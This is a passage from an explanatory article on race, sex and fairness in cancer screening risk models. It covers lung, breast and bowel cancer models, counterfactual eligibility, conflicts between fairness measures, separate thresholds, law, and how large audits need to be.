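| Black women: predicted cancers divided by observed | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Black women rated at intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% |
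| Share of Black women's advanced cancers in that group | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women: predicted cancers divided by observed | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Asian women rated at intermediate or high risk | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Share of Asian women's advanced cancers in that group | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| AUROC, all women | 0.682 | 0.677 |

The perfect calibration scores of 1.00 are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers checked calibration on the same data they used to fit the model. But the 39% underestimate for Black women is much too large to dismiss as chance, even though it barely affects the AUROC. Including race raises all Black women's estimates together and hardly changes their order, so the model ranks Black women against one another about as well without race (AUROC 0.656) as with it (0.653).

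Removing race from the model would exclude roughly 53 of the 192 advanced cancers in Black women from the higher-risk group and add about 8 of the 72 in Asian women. Including race therefore covers more cancers overall, but causes more false alarms among Black women who will never have the disease. It also leaves 94% of Asian women's advanced cancers outside the higher-risk group, which may fairly reflect their low average risk but is unlikely to reassure an Asian woman with cancer.

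The case for including race depends on the quality of the label. Health records are unlikely to omit advanced cancers and deaths, so these make more reliable labels. But in the earlier example of two groups with equal risk and unequal records, the model could mistake the difference in records for a difference in risk because it knew each person's group. Including race can also compensate for flawed inputs, as Zink and colleagues argued about family history.

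### A lung screening rule without race

The USPSTF's rule for lung screening uses age and smoking history but not race. In *Using Prediction Models to Reduce Persistent Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Landy, Young and colleagues (2021) tested whether the draft of the current rule would narrow racial gaps as intended. They used LYFS-CT, which the American College of Chest Physicians recommends, to estimate how much life each person would gain from three yearly CT scans. For each racial and ethnic group, they added up these gains and calculated what share would go to people who met the rule.

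| Share of gainable life-years | 2013 rule | 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48.3% | 64.5% |
| African American | 33.4% | 48.5% |
| Asian American | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Hispanic American | 24.8% | 37.0% |

Every group gained, but White Americans gained the most percentage points. The gap between White and African American people grew from 15 points to 16, and the other gaps grew by more. The researchers concluded that the draft might increase disparities, but that conclusion depends partly on comparing groups by differences instead of ratios. The African American share rose from 69% of the White share to 75%, and the Hispanic share rose from 51% to 57%. Only Asian Americans fell further behind on both measures.

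When the researchers added people whom the draft excluded but LYFS-CT rated as likely to benefit, the gap between White and African American people almost disappeared (76.8% and 75.5%). The Hispanic gap shrank only slightly, and the Asian gap did not change. Landy and Young explain in *Can prediction models reduce racial/ethnic disparities in lung screening eligibility criteria?* that many Hispanic and Asian Americans who die of lung cancer smoked little. About 30% of lung cancer deaths among smokers and former smokers in these groups occur in people with fewer than 10 pack-years, compared with 19% among African Americans and 9% among White people. Selecting such people is hard without also scanning many others who have little to gain.

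### Deleting race from LYFS-CT

LYFS-CT uses race to estimate both the risk of death from lung cancer and the risk of death from any cause, which determines life expectancy. African Americans have 1.48 times the lung cancer death rate of White people with the same recorded risk factors, which raises their estimated benefit from screening. They also have 1.22 times the death rate from all causes, which lowers the estimated benefit because a person saved from lung cancer has fewer years left to live.

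In their 2023 study, Landy and colleagues refitted both parts of the model without race. It then predicted only 72% as many lung cancer deaths as occurred among African Americans, while its calibration for White people hardly changed. The effects of the other risk factors also barely changed, so they did not make up for the removal of race.

The team applied both versions of the model to a survey representing 44 million Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. People were eligible if screening was predicted to add at least 16.2 days of life, which is an average across everyone screened, most of whom gain nothing. When race was removed from the model, 413,813 African Americans lost eligibility, a fall of 39%. Hispanic eligibility more than doubled and Asian eligibility rose by 73%. According to the original model, the African Americans who lost eligibility would have gained 18.5 days on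 average, compared with 13.5 for the newly eligible Hispanic people and 13.9 for the newly eligible Asian people.

These figures assume that the model that includes race is right. That is reasonable for African Americans, because its predictions came within 3% of the observed deaths, although there were only 98 lung cancer deaths in that group. Among Asian Americans there were only four, and the ratio of predicted to observed deaths could have been anywhere from 0.26 to 2.47, which is too imprecise to use for recalibrating the model for them.

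### How counterfactual eligibility works

Landy's team wanted to keep the accurate estimate of lung cancer risk without penalising African Americans for a shorter life expectancy, which partly results from poor access to care. Their solution, counterfactual eligibility, was to determine whether a person would qualify if the model predicted their life expectancy as though they were White.

The invented example below follows a Black woman of 62 through the calculation. Screening prevents about 20% of lung cancer deaths.

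| | Her own race | White for life expectancy only | White for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of lung cancer death without screening | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Chance that screening prevents it | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| Years gained if it does | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Average gain | 15.3 days | 17.5 days | 11.8 days |

The model first calculates her gain as usual and gets 15.3 days, less than the 16.2 she needs to qualify. It then keeps her lung cancer risk but substitutes the life expectancy of a White woman with the same age, habits and illnesses, which gives 17.5 days. The programme uses the higher result, so she qualifies and nobody loses eligibility because of the substitution.

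The last column shows why it matters which estimates treat her as White. If the model also does this when it estimates her lung cancer risk, her gain drops to 11.8 days, so the higher result is still the original 15.3. When the researchers tried this version on the survey data, it added no African Americans. It added 270,941 Hispanic and Asian people, because treating them as White raises their estimated lung cancer risk. By the original model's estimates, they would gain less than 14 days each.

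When the substitution was applied only to life expectancy, the number of eligible African Americans rose by 13%, or 138,473 people, and eligibility in other groups did not change. The online version of LYFS-CT now works this way. The newly eligible people would gain an average of 15.5 days, so including them reduces the programme's efficiency only slightly.

Although no one becomes ineligible under this method, it has drawbacks. It needs 138,473 more places, and if a programme has a fixed number of scans, someone else must wait. A White woman whose estimated gain is also 15.3 days remains ineligible, even if poverty has shortened her life expectancy in much the same way. The substitution does not lengthen the Black woman's actual life expectancy, so her expected benefit is still 15.3 days. Counterfactual eligibility is a defensible way to handle a small unfairness near the threshold, but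 it would be harder to defend if it admitted people far below the threshold.

### A mixed result for bowel cancer

The strongest claims for including race sometimes go beyond what the data support. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 Californians after surgery for colorectal cancer. Their models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to follow each patient. Predicting recurrence differs from screening healthy people, but it raises the same question of whether to include race.

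The researchers compared a model without race, one that included it, one that let every risk factor's effect vary by race, and separate models for each group. At a threshold of 5%, the first two missed the following shares of recurrences.

| Recurrences missed | Race left out | Race included |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% |

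Including race made the model better calibrated for Black patients and reduced the largest gap in missed recurrences. Khor and colleagues concluded that leaving race out could lead to worse care for minority patients. But the overall share of recurrences missed stayed at about 7%. Judging by the recurrence rates, the model that included race missed around ten more recurrences in White patients and ten fewer in everyone else, with a difference of about one person among Black patients.

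False alarm rates became much less equal. Among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer did not return, the share above the threshold rose from 64% to 82%, while among White patients it fell from 69% to 64%. The team also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up. Including race improved net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but worsened it for White and Black patients. The more elaborate models did no better overall, probably because the smaller groups had too few recurrences. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely had a higher net benefit than any of the four approaches.

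### How many decisions change

Even a badly miscalibrated model leads to the right decision for most people, because most people's risk is far from the threshold. Coots and colleagues estimated how often removing race would change decisions, using established US models for breast cancer, lung cancer and heart disease. To remove race, they calculated each person's risk as if they belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other risk factors. The averaged estimates were clearly wrong for some groups. But with or without race, 97% of people received the same decision about drugs to prevent breast cancer, and 95% received the same decision about lung cancer screening.

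The people whose decisions changed also stood to gain or lose little. A 3% threshold means that screening is only just worthwhile for someone with a 3% risk. If finding a cancer is worth 1 unit, the downsides of screening must amount to 0.03 units. For a woman with a true risk of 3.3%, the expected gain is 0.033 minus 0.03, or 0.003 units, so wrongly excluding her does little harm on average. In the lung cancer analysis, including race added 1.76 units of benefit per 10,000 people to the 158 provided by the model without race.

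This result is consistent with Landy's 39%. The changes that Landy's team found in the three minority groups amount to about 715,000 people, under 2% of the 44 million in the analysis. They look large because they fall almost entirely on small groups with few eligible people. The effect of race could reasonably seem modest to a health minister and serious to a Black patient group.

Including race in the model matters more when a programme lacks the capacity to screen everyone who would benefit. If a shortage of scanners raises the threshold to 6%, wrongly excluding someone with a 6.3% risk loses 0.033 units, eleven times as much as before. Giving the scan to another person with nearly the same risk recovers some of that loss. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were accurate, so their figures probably overstate the benefit of including race. A programme that rations scarce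 scans has a stronger reason to include race than one with plenty of capacity and a well-chosen threshold, which can give more weight to patients' objections.

### The Gail model today

The breast cancer model in that analysis was the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*, also known as the Gail model. Removing race made it overestimate Asian women's risk, so its race term lowers their estimates. The tool is still online, and Fortune reported that its algorithm was last revised in 2017.

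The institute warns that the tool may underestimate risk in Black women who have had a biopsy and in Hispanic women born outside the United States. A race term can therefore be accurate for a group on average but inaccurate for an identifiable part of it. The tool's estimates for American Indian and Alaska Native women rely partly on data from White women.

A woman's estimate may also be wrong for reasons other than race. In *Predicting breast cancer risk in a racially diverse, community‐based sample*, Meadows, Figueroa and colleagues (2022) ran the Gail model and two others on Black and White women who had answered an online survey. Among women who were eligible for all three models and rated at high risk by at least one, the models' lifetime risk estimates for the same woman differed by a median of 14.3 percentage points. Selecting women with at least one high score exaggerates the disagreement,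 but a clinic's choice of model could easily matter more than whether that model includes race.

### Replacing race with its causes

Almost everyone in this debate would prefer to measure the causes directly. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, by several of LYFS-CT's developers, accepts that models would not need race if they could include the factors it captures. Khor and colleagues note that in some other areas of medicine, such as estimating kidney function, researchers have already replaced race without losing accuracy.

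The lung cancer model LYFS-CT already includes education, detailed smoking history and 12 other illnesses, but these don't account for African Americans' higher death rate from lung cancer. Researchers would need better data on the remaining causes, such as pollution and how people smoke, but few medical records contain this information.

*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024) examined race and neighbourhood deprivation as predictors of bowel cancer and its most dangerous precursors. Before the researchers added deprivation, race contributed little. African Americans had 1.08 times the odds of White Americans (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.54). But when the researchers built a separate model for each group, only age and years of smoking appeared in both. Family history was in the model for White Americans but not in the one for African Americans, much as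 Zink's team found in the South. Small samples can produce such differences by chance, so the finding is a reason to test each predictor by group but doesn't prove that each group needs its own model.

### Polygenic scores and ancestry

Polygenic scores raise a separate problem because most of the genetic studies behind them recruited people of European ancestry. Peter Kraft of the National Cancer Institute points this out about breast cancer, and the PHG Foundation makes the same criticism of the polygenic part of models such as BOADICEA.

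A genetic study usually identifies a marker near the variant that affects risk, not the variant itself. The marker can predict risk because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Suppose a variant raises risk by 20%. In the population studied, 95% of people with the marker carry the variant, compared with 5% of people without it, so the marker appears to raise risk by about 18%. In another population, whose DNA has been shuffled differently over many generations, the figures might be 60% and 40%. There the marker raises risk by only about 4%, but a score based on the original study still counts it as 18%.

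Scores also leave out variants that are common in one population but too rare in the studied population for researchers to detect. Markers differ in frequency between populations for reasons unrelated to cancer, which can raise or lower a whole group's average score. If a laboratory defines "the top 10%" using European data, it may put far too many or too few people from another population above the cutoff.

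Self-reported race is a poor guide to which score a person needs. Two people who describe themselves as Black may have very different proportions of African and European ancestry, and populations within Africa differ greatly. "Hispanic" covers people with varying mixtures of European, Indigenous American and African ancestry, while "Asian" covers both Indians and Japanese. Ancestry is a matter of degree and can vary along a person's genome, so it is better for a laboratory to estimate it from the DNA sample it uses for the score.

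A model could reasonably use genetic ancestry to calculate the polygenic score and self-reported race to choose the cancer rates. Ancestry can't simply replace race throughout the model, because DNA doesn't contain information about exposure to pollution or access to a doctor. The model also needs population cancer rates to turn a relative score into an absolute risk, and US registries report those rates by race and ethnicity.

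Larger and more varied studies are starting to help. AZoLifeSciences' *Ancestry-Specific Genetic Models Advance Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Chicago built new breast cancer scores from the genetic data of more than 36,000 women. These predicted risk in women of African ancestry significantly better than existing scores did. But the existing scores worked poorly for these women, so the new ones may still be less accurate than the best scores for women of European ancestry. Until a score is similarly accurate in each group, adding it to a screening programme will mainly benefit the people genetic research already serves best.

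### What the law requires

US law does not ban race from risk models outright. The 2024 federal rule on discrimination in healthcare (available from GovInfo) includes a section on "patient care decision support tools". Organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. A hospital that uses a race-adjusted model should therefore be ready to justify it with evidence of how it affects each group.

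A federal court has since struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). The US health department, HHS (2026), announced in June that the core protections remain in effect, and the section on decision tools appears to be unaffected.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. An Asian woman could claim direct discrimination if a model's race term moved her below a threshold, and a good overall outcome generally wouldn't excuse it. The Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A race-blind model that underestimates Black women's risk could lead to a claim of this kind.

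The EU's Racial Equality Directive makes the same distinction and covers healthcare. British and EU data protection law give ethnic origin and genetic data special protection, so a programme needs a specific legal ground, such as the provision of healthcare, to process them. It needs one even if it collects ethnicity only to check whether a race-blind model works equally well for all ethnic groups.

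## Testing whether errors fall equally across groups

A model can treat racial groups unequally whether or not it includes race. To check for this, a reviewer has to compare the model's results between groups, which may be defined by race, sex, age or schooling. The reviewer also has to choose what to compare, because different reasonable measures of fairness can show different groups to be worse off.

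### Four things a programme might equalise

| Measure | Equal when | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | An estimate of 2% means a 2% risk in every group | Anyone whose care depends on the estimate |
| Sensitivity | The same share of each group's future cancers lies above the threshold | People who will get cancer |
| Number needed to screen | The programme selects the same number of people per cancer in every group | People selected for screening, most of whom will never get the cancer |
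| Share eligible | The same proportion of each group qualifies | Groups with a history of poor access to care |

The share of each group eligible for screening is the easiest measure to check, because it doesn't require years of follow-up. It is also the weakest guide to which groups need screening. If cancer is twice as common in one group as in another, offering screening to the same share of both underserves the group with more cancer.

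*Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* compared each group's ratio of eligible people to lung cancers and found a 53% gap between African Americans and White people under the US rule. This ratio adjusts for need, but it is hard to interpret because it equals sensitivity multiplied by the number needed to screen. It rises when the programme covers more of a group's cancers, but also when the programme selects people from that group less efficiently, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean that the group is better served.

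### Why the measures conflict

Two groups rarely have the same incidence of cancer, and when they differ, a programme can't equalise everything. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a share *p* of a group will get cancer, and call the share of selected people who get cancer the positive predictive value, or PPV. (The number needed to screen is 1 divided by the PPV.) The selected people who will get cancer make up *p* × sensitivity of the group. For each of them, the programme also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV people who stay free of cancer. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of the people who stay free of cancer:

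False-positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but a different *p*, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows this for a PPV of 5% and a sensitivity of 60%.

| Per 10,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Get cancer | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Selected, and get cancer | 120 | 60 |
| Selected, and do not get cancer | 2,280 | 1,140 |
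| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Number needed to screen | 20 | 20 |
| False-positive rate | 23.3% | 11.5% |
| Share eligible | 24% | 12% |

A healthy person in Group A is twice as likely as one in Group B to be scanned unnecessarily. People in Group B could also object that only half as many of them qualify. If the programme responded by selecting 2,400 people from Group B as well, and they included all 100 of the group's cancers, the number needed to screen would still rise to 24, and Group B would no longer match Group A on efficiency or sensitivity.

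*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The software's defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct. In ProPublica's Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value could not also have equal error rates. A high score in court can bring a harsher penalty, but in screening it brings an offer of care, so missing someone is usually the more serious error there.

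Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They required calibration in each group, and required both groups to have the same average score among people who get the outcome (*x*) and the same average among people who don't (*y*). In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its incidence (*p*), so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0), only one value of *p* solves this equation for any given *x* and *y*. If *x* is 4% and *y* is 2%, for example, *p* has to be 2.04%. Two groups with different incidence therefore can't share both averages.

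The conflict applies to any method of selection, including a doctor's judgement or a rule based only on age. A programme that screens everyone in the table has 100% sensitivity and a 100% false-positive rate in both groups, and both groups are equally eligible. But it screens 50 people for each cancer in Group A and 100 in Group B.

The theorems don't explain every gap, however. At equal PPV and sensitivity, the ratio between two groups' false-positive rates equals the ratio between their odds of cancer. In the southern US cohort that Zink's team studied, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed colorectal cancer, which would make the false-positive rate only about 16% higher for Black participants. If one group's rate were double the other's, most of that gap would need another explanation.

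### Unequal sensitivity from a perfect estimate

Sensitivity can differ between groups even when a model estimates everyone's risk exactly. In the next example, everyone has a true risk of either 4% or 0.5%, and the programme screens people above 3%.

| Per 10,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 4% risk | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancers among them | 120 | 40 |
| People with a 0.5% risk | 7,000 | 9,000 |
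| Cancers among them | 35 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 47% |
| Number needed to screen | 25 | 25 |

The programme treats people with the same risk alike, yet it misses more than half of Group B's cancers because most of those cancers occur among the group's many low-risk members. Raising Group B's sensitivity to 77% would mean screening about 5,200 more of its members, one in every 200 of whom would have cancer.

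A model that leaves out a risk factor found mainly in Group B could produce the same figures. As with unrecorded family histories, a calibration check would not reveal the problem. A large gap in sensitivity is therefore a good reason to look for a missing risk factor in the group with lower sensitivity before changing a threshold.

### Sixteen lung cancer models in four groups

In June 2026, Feng, Guida and colleagues published the largest test of these measures in cancer screening, *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models*. They applied 16 models to 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had smoked, in 12 cohorts. To compare the models fairly with the 2021 US rule, they set each model's threshold to select the same number of people as the rule, 38.0% of the total. The table combines their figures with those from Wong's *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across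 populations*.

| | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6,390 | 9,781 | 39,872 | 585,787 |
| Eligible under the US rule | 28% | 28% | 34% | 39% |
| Models that underestimated risk | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Models that clearly raised both eligibility and sensitivity | None | None | 6 | 16 |

Among Black participants, 11 of the 16 models predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred (an expected-to-observed ratio below 0.75). If a programme used such a model with a fixed threshold of 2%, a Black smoker would need a true risk of about 2.7% to qualify. The error matters less when a programme sets its threshold to fill a fixed number of places, as Feng's team did. A model that underestimated everyone's risk by a quarter would then select the same people as a correct one. Black smokers would lose places only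 to the extent that the model underestimated their risk more than other people's.

The models also ranked people by risk less accurately in some groups. Discrimination was lower in Asian participants than in every other group for 13 models, and lower in Black than in White participants for 15, although Wong describes the differences as small overall. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, led the study, and its statement *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026) notes that the models' developers had used mainly White participants. This may have affected the rankings, since ALARM, a model built in a Chinese population, ranked Asian Americans better than any of the Western models did, according to epocrates' *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria* (2026).

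Even so, every model was more efficient on average than the US rule and differed less in efficiency between groups. The average number needed to screen was 36.5 for PLCOm2012 and 40.1 for LYFS-CT, the two best performers, compared with 54.7 for the US rule. Six models raised the share of Black participants who qualified for screening from 34% to between 37% and 43%, and covered 68% to 77% of cancers among Black participants.

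Because the total number of places was fixed, any model that gave more places to both Black and White participants must have given fewer to Asian and Hispanic participants, the smallest groups. No strategy could optimise eligibility, sensitivity and efficiency together while reducing the differences between groups. Feng and colleagues favoured PLCOm2012 and LYFS-CT because they prioritised efficiency, but epocrates notes that prioritising equal eligibility or equal sensitivity would have favoured different models.

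The study is strong evidence that risk models use scans more efficiently than the US rule. Part of the trade-off it found is unavoidable, because lung cancer rates differ between the groups. But the theorems don't require a model to rank Asian smokers' risk poorly or to underestimate Black smokers' risk, and better data could reduce both errors.

### Models that read the scans

The models in Feng's study are used to choose whom to scan. Gaur and colleagues tested models that assess the scans of people already in a screening programme, where an error can delay a diagnosis or lead to an unnecessary biopsy. They used 5,911 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, of which 581 showed cancer. The three models were Sybil; Venkadesh21, which estimates whether a nodule, or spot on the lung, is malignant; and PanCan2b, an older statistical calculator that does the same.

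Sybil's AUROC was 0.88 in women and 0.81 in men. At a threshold that 90% of all cancer-free scans fell below, Sybil flagged 66% of the cancers in women and 53% in men. Cancer was present in about 10% of scans for both sexes, so unequal incidence can't explain the difference. Under-representation of men doesn't explain it either, since 58% of the scans in Sybil's training data came from men. But earlier tests on other scans from the same trial and at two American hospitals found no such gap, so it may not appear everywhere.

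The nodule model's result by race attracted more attention. At 90% specificity, the model flagged 69% of the cancers in White participants but only 39% of those in Black participants. Only 28 scans from Black participants showed cancer, and the model flagged about 11 of them. It would have flagged about 19 at the rate for White participants, so the finding depends on roughly eight scans. The 95% confidence interval was 23% to 59% for Black participants and 65% to 73% for White participants. The true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to more than 40 percentage points.

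Gaur's team made 147 comparisons of this kind (three models, seven characteristics, and several measures and thresholds), so some large gaps will appear by chance. But the model also missed more cancers in Black participants at the other two thresholds, though the intervals overlapped there. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms in this group. This pattern suggests that the scores are too low for Black participants, which recalibration could partly correct. The result justifies a larger test, but it is too imprecise to show how badly the model performs.

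### Looking for an innocent explanation

A performance gap may reflect a clinical difference between groups instead of a fault in the model. If scans with emphysema are harder to read and one group has more emphysema, any reader will do worse in that group. Gaur and colleagues searched for such confounders. For each gap they found, they took the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between the two groups. They then compared the groups again for each factor, first among people with it and then among people without it. If the gap remained in either set, they concluded that the factor did not explain it.

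Of the men, 34% had done work that was dangerous for the lungs without wearing a mask, compared with 13% of the women. Sybil's AUROC was 0.79 for both sexes among people with this history, but 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men among the rest, so the team ruled out this exposure as the explanation for the gap between the sexes. Emphysema, however, did seem to explain why Sybil performed worse in people with a low body mass index.

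Only accounting for height made the gap between men and women statistically insignificant. The team did not accept height as an explanation, because it has no strong link with lung cancer. The test was also weak, because only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches. That leaves perhaps 15 scans with cancer among tall women, so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

The same shortage makes the racial gap harder to explain. Among participants with high blood pressure, the nodule model flagged 19% of the cancers in Black participants and 65% of those in White participants, but the figure for Black participants comes from only 16 scans. The method also tests one factor at a time, so it can miss a combination of factors, and the team acknowledged having too few scans to test several together. They called the gap unfair because none of the factors they could measure accounted for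 it, but 28 cancers are a weak basis for ruling out explanations.

All three models also raised false alarms more often in people who had not finished high school. At the threshold where it caught 90% of all cancers, Sybil flagged 64% of the cancer-free scans from this group and 49% of those from everyone else. Age and larger nodules explained the difference for PanCan2b, but not for the two deep-learning models.

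### Separate thresholds for different groups

When a model performs unequally across groups, a programme can give each group its own threshold. If the model underestimates one group's risk by a quarter, lowering that group's threshold from 2% to 1.5% corrects the error, and people with the same true risk receive the same screening offer. But separate thresholds give people with the same risk different offers if the estimates are already right.

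*Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* calculated what the second kind would require in US lung cancer screening, using LYFS-CT's estimates of how much longer each person would live if screened.

| | African American | White | Asian American | Hispanic American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible at a single threshold of 16.2 days | 27% | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| Share of the group's gainable life covered | 60% | 54% | 35% | 26% |
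| Threshold that makes 36% eligible | 12.4 days | 9.5 days | 5.6 days | 5.2 days |
| Threshold that covers 65% of gainable life | 13.8 days | 12.6 days | 7.3 days | 6.5 days |
| People screened per 10 years of life gained, at the 65% threshold | 138 | 148 | 259 | 285 |

To cover 65% of the life that screening could add in every group, the programme would screen a Hispanic man with an expected gain of 7 days and refuse an African American man with an expected gain of 13 days. It would also expose about twice as many Hispanic people as African Americans to false alarms and biopsies for the same benefit. The researchers left the choice of measure to guideline committees, but asked them to state openly which one they put first.

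Blume and Aldrich, two of those researchers, argue for separate thresholds in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*, which compared ten strategies in 52,667 current and former smokers from the southern United States, 65% of them Black. Most existing strategies covered a smaller share of the cancers in Black participants (46% to 73%) than in White participants (72% to 80%). Replacing pack-years with years of smoking narrowed the gap but selected 71% of the Black participants who stayed free of lung cancer. Thresholds tailored by race covered 71% to 73% of the cancers in Black participants and 72% to 74% in White participants, with a false-positive rate of about 50% in both groups.

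Separate thresholds help Black smokers here but would hurt them in the LYFS-CT calculation, because LYFS-CT already gives African Americans a high estimated benefit, whereas the usual criteria miss many who go on to develop cancer. The theorems also apply to Blume and Aldrich's result. If sensitivity and false-positive rates match across the two groups, the number needed to screen must differ unless both have the same incidence.

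### A lower stool-test cut-off for women

Bowel screening is a less contentious example because some countries already use separate cut-offs for men and women. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures blood in a stool sample, and programmes offer a colonoscopy to people whose result is above a cut-off. Women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in the sample than men with the disease, so a single cut-off misses a larger share of cancers in women. The programme in the Stockholm and Gotland region of Sweden set its cut-off at 80 micrograms of blood per gram of stool for men and 40 for women. The invented figures below show the effect that separate cut-offs can have.

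| Per 10,000 people tested | Men, cut-off 80 | Women, cut-off 80 | Women, cut-off 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have cancer | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sent for colonoscopy | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| Cancers found | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies per cancer found | 14 | 23 | 29 |

The lower cut-off gives women the same sensitivity as men and finds three more cancers, but it takes 150 more colonoscopies, or 50 for each extra cancer. Colonoscopy is unpleasant and occasionally causes bleeding or a perforated bowel, and many health services don't have enough staff to do more. Using the same 150 colonoscopies for men just below their cut-off might find four cancers. Even at the single cut-off, the test misses more cancers in men than in women, because men have more of them.

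The choice of measure determines whether the cut-off should go up or down. Sarkeala (2024), presenting Finland's programme, noted that both sensitivity and PPV are higher in men. Equalising sensitivity would therefore require a lower cut-off for women. But a positive result is already less likely to mean cancer in a woman, so equalising the number of colonoscopies per cancer found would require a higher cut-off for women.

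Countries have adopted or studied separate cut-offs for different reasons. In Stockholm and Gotland, the aim was for similar proportions of men and women to test positive. In Finland, the aim was a similar relative reduction in deaths, after bowel cancer deaths in an earlier programme with an older stool test had fallen among men and risen among women, though neither change was statistically significant. A Danish study of 531,828 people, described by Physician's Weekly, looked for the cut-offs with the best overall accuracy and found that lower cut-offs for older people and higher ones for younger people improved both sensitivity and specificity.

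Evidence on outcomes gives only modest support for a lower cut-off in women. *Sex- and Age-Stratified Outcomes of Colonoscopy Versus Faecal Immunochemical Testing* (Castells Garangou, 2026) found that screening reduced bowel cancer deaths about equally in both sexes, and that men still died of the disease more often. If women already benefit as much as men, missing a larger share of their cancers may matter less than it appears. *Benefits of Colorectal Cancer Screening Using FIT with Varying Positivity Thresholds* (Harlass, Knudsen and colleagues, 2025) modelled many combinations of cut-offs by age and sex. In the most cost-effective combinations, cut-offs for men were equal to or higher than those for women. But uniform cut-offs differed from these by at most one day of healthy life per person, and cost up to $112 more per person.

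A lower cut-off for women is reasonable where colonoscopies are plentiful, but harder to defend where each extra colonoscopy for a woman delays one for a man at higher risk. Raising the men's cut-off would also equalise sensitivity, but it would miss more cancers in men and find no more in women. A programme that looked only at the gap in sensitivity could count that as progress, so programmes should report each group's results as well as the difference.

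### Choosing groups and measures before seeing the results

An audit should begin with a written plan that names the groups, the measures, the threshold and the size of gap that would lead to action. Without a plan, developers and critics can each report whichever of the four measures best supports their case. If no real gaps exist, a reviewer who tests 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will still find one significant gap on average.

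The groups tested should include any that the law protects and any for which there is a specific reason for concern, such as people with limited English if the model uses family history. Broad categories should be divided where there are enough people in each subgroup. The plan should also require checking calibration across the range of risk, because a group's average predicted risk can be right while its high scores are too low. The calibration slope measures how fast observed risk rises with predicted risk, and should equal 1. Physician's Weekly reports that the slope for PLCOm2012 was 2.45 in Latinos and 1.66 in Japanese Americans before researchers recalibrated the model. Afterwards, the slopes across all groups ranged from 0.79 to 1.4.

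### How many cancers an audit needs

The precision of an audit depends mostly on the number of cancers in each group, not the number of people. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error.

| Cancers in the group | People needed at 2% incidence | Margin on a sensitivity of 60% | Margin on the ratio of predicted to observed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1,400 | ±18 points | ±37% |
| 100 | 5,000 | ±10 points | ±20% |
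| 400 | 20,000 | ±5 points | ±10% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | ±3 points | ±6% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities of 60% and 50%, a reviewer needs about 385 cancers in each group, or about 200 in the smaller group if the other is very large. A reviewer needs fewer cancers, about 95, for the same chance of detecting serious miscalibration, such as a model that predicts only three quarters of a group's cancers. A programme can estimate the share of a group that is eligible without any cancer data, so it can use 1,000 people to estimate that share to within about three percentage points before it invites anyone.

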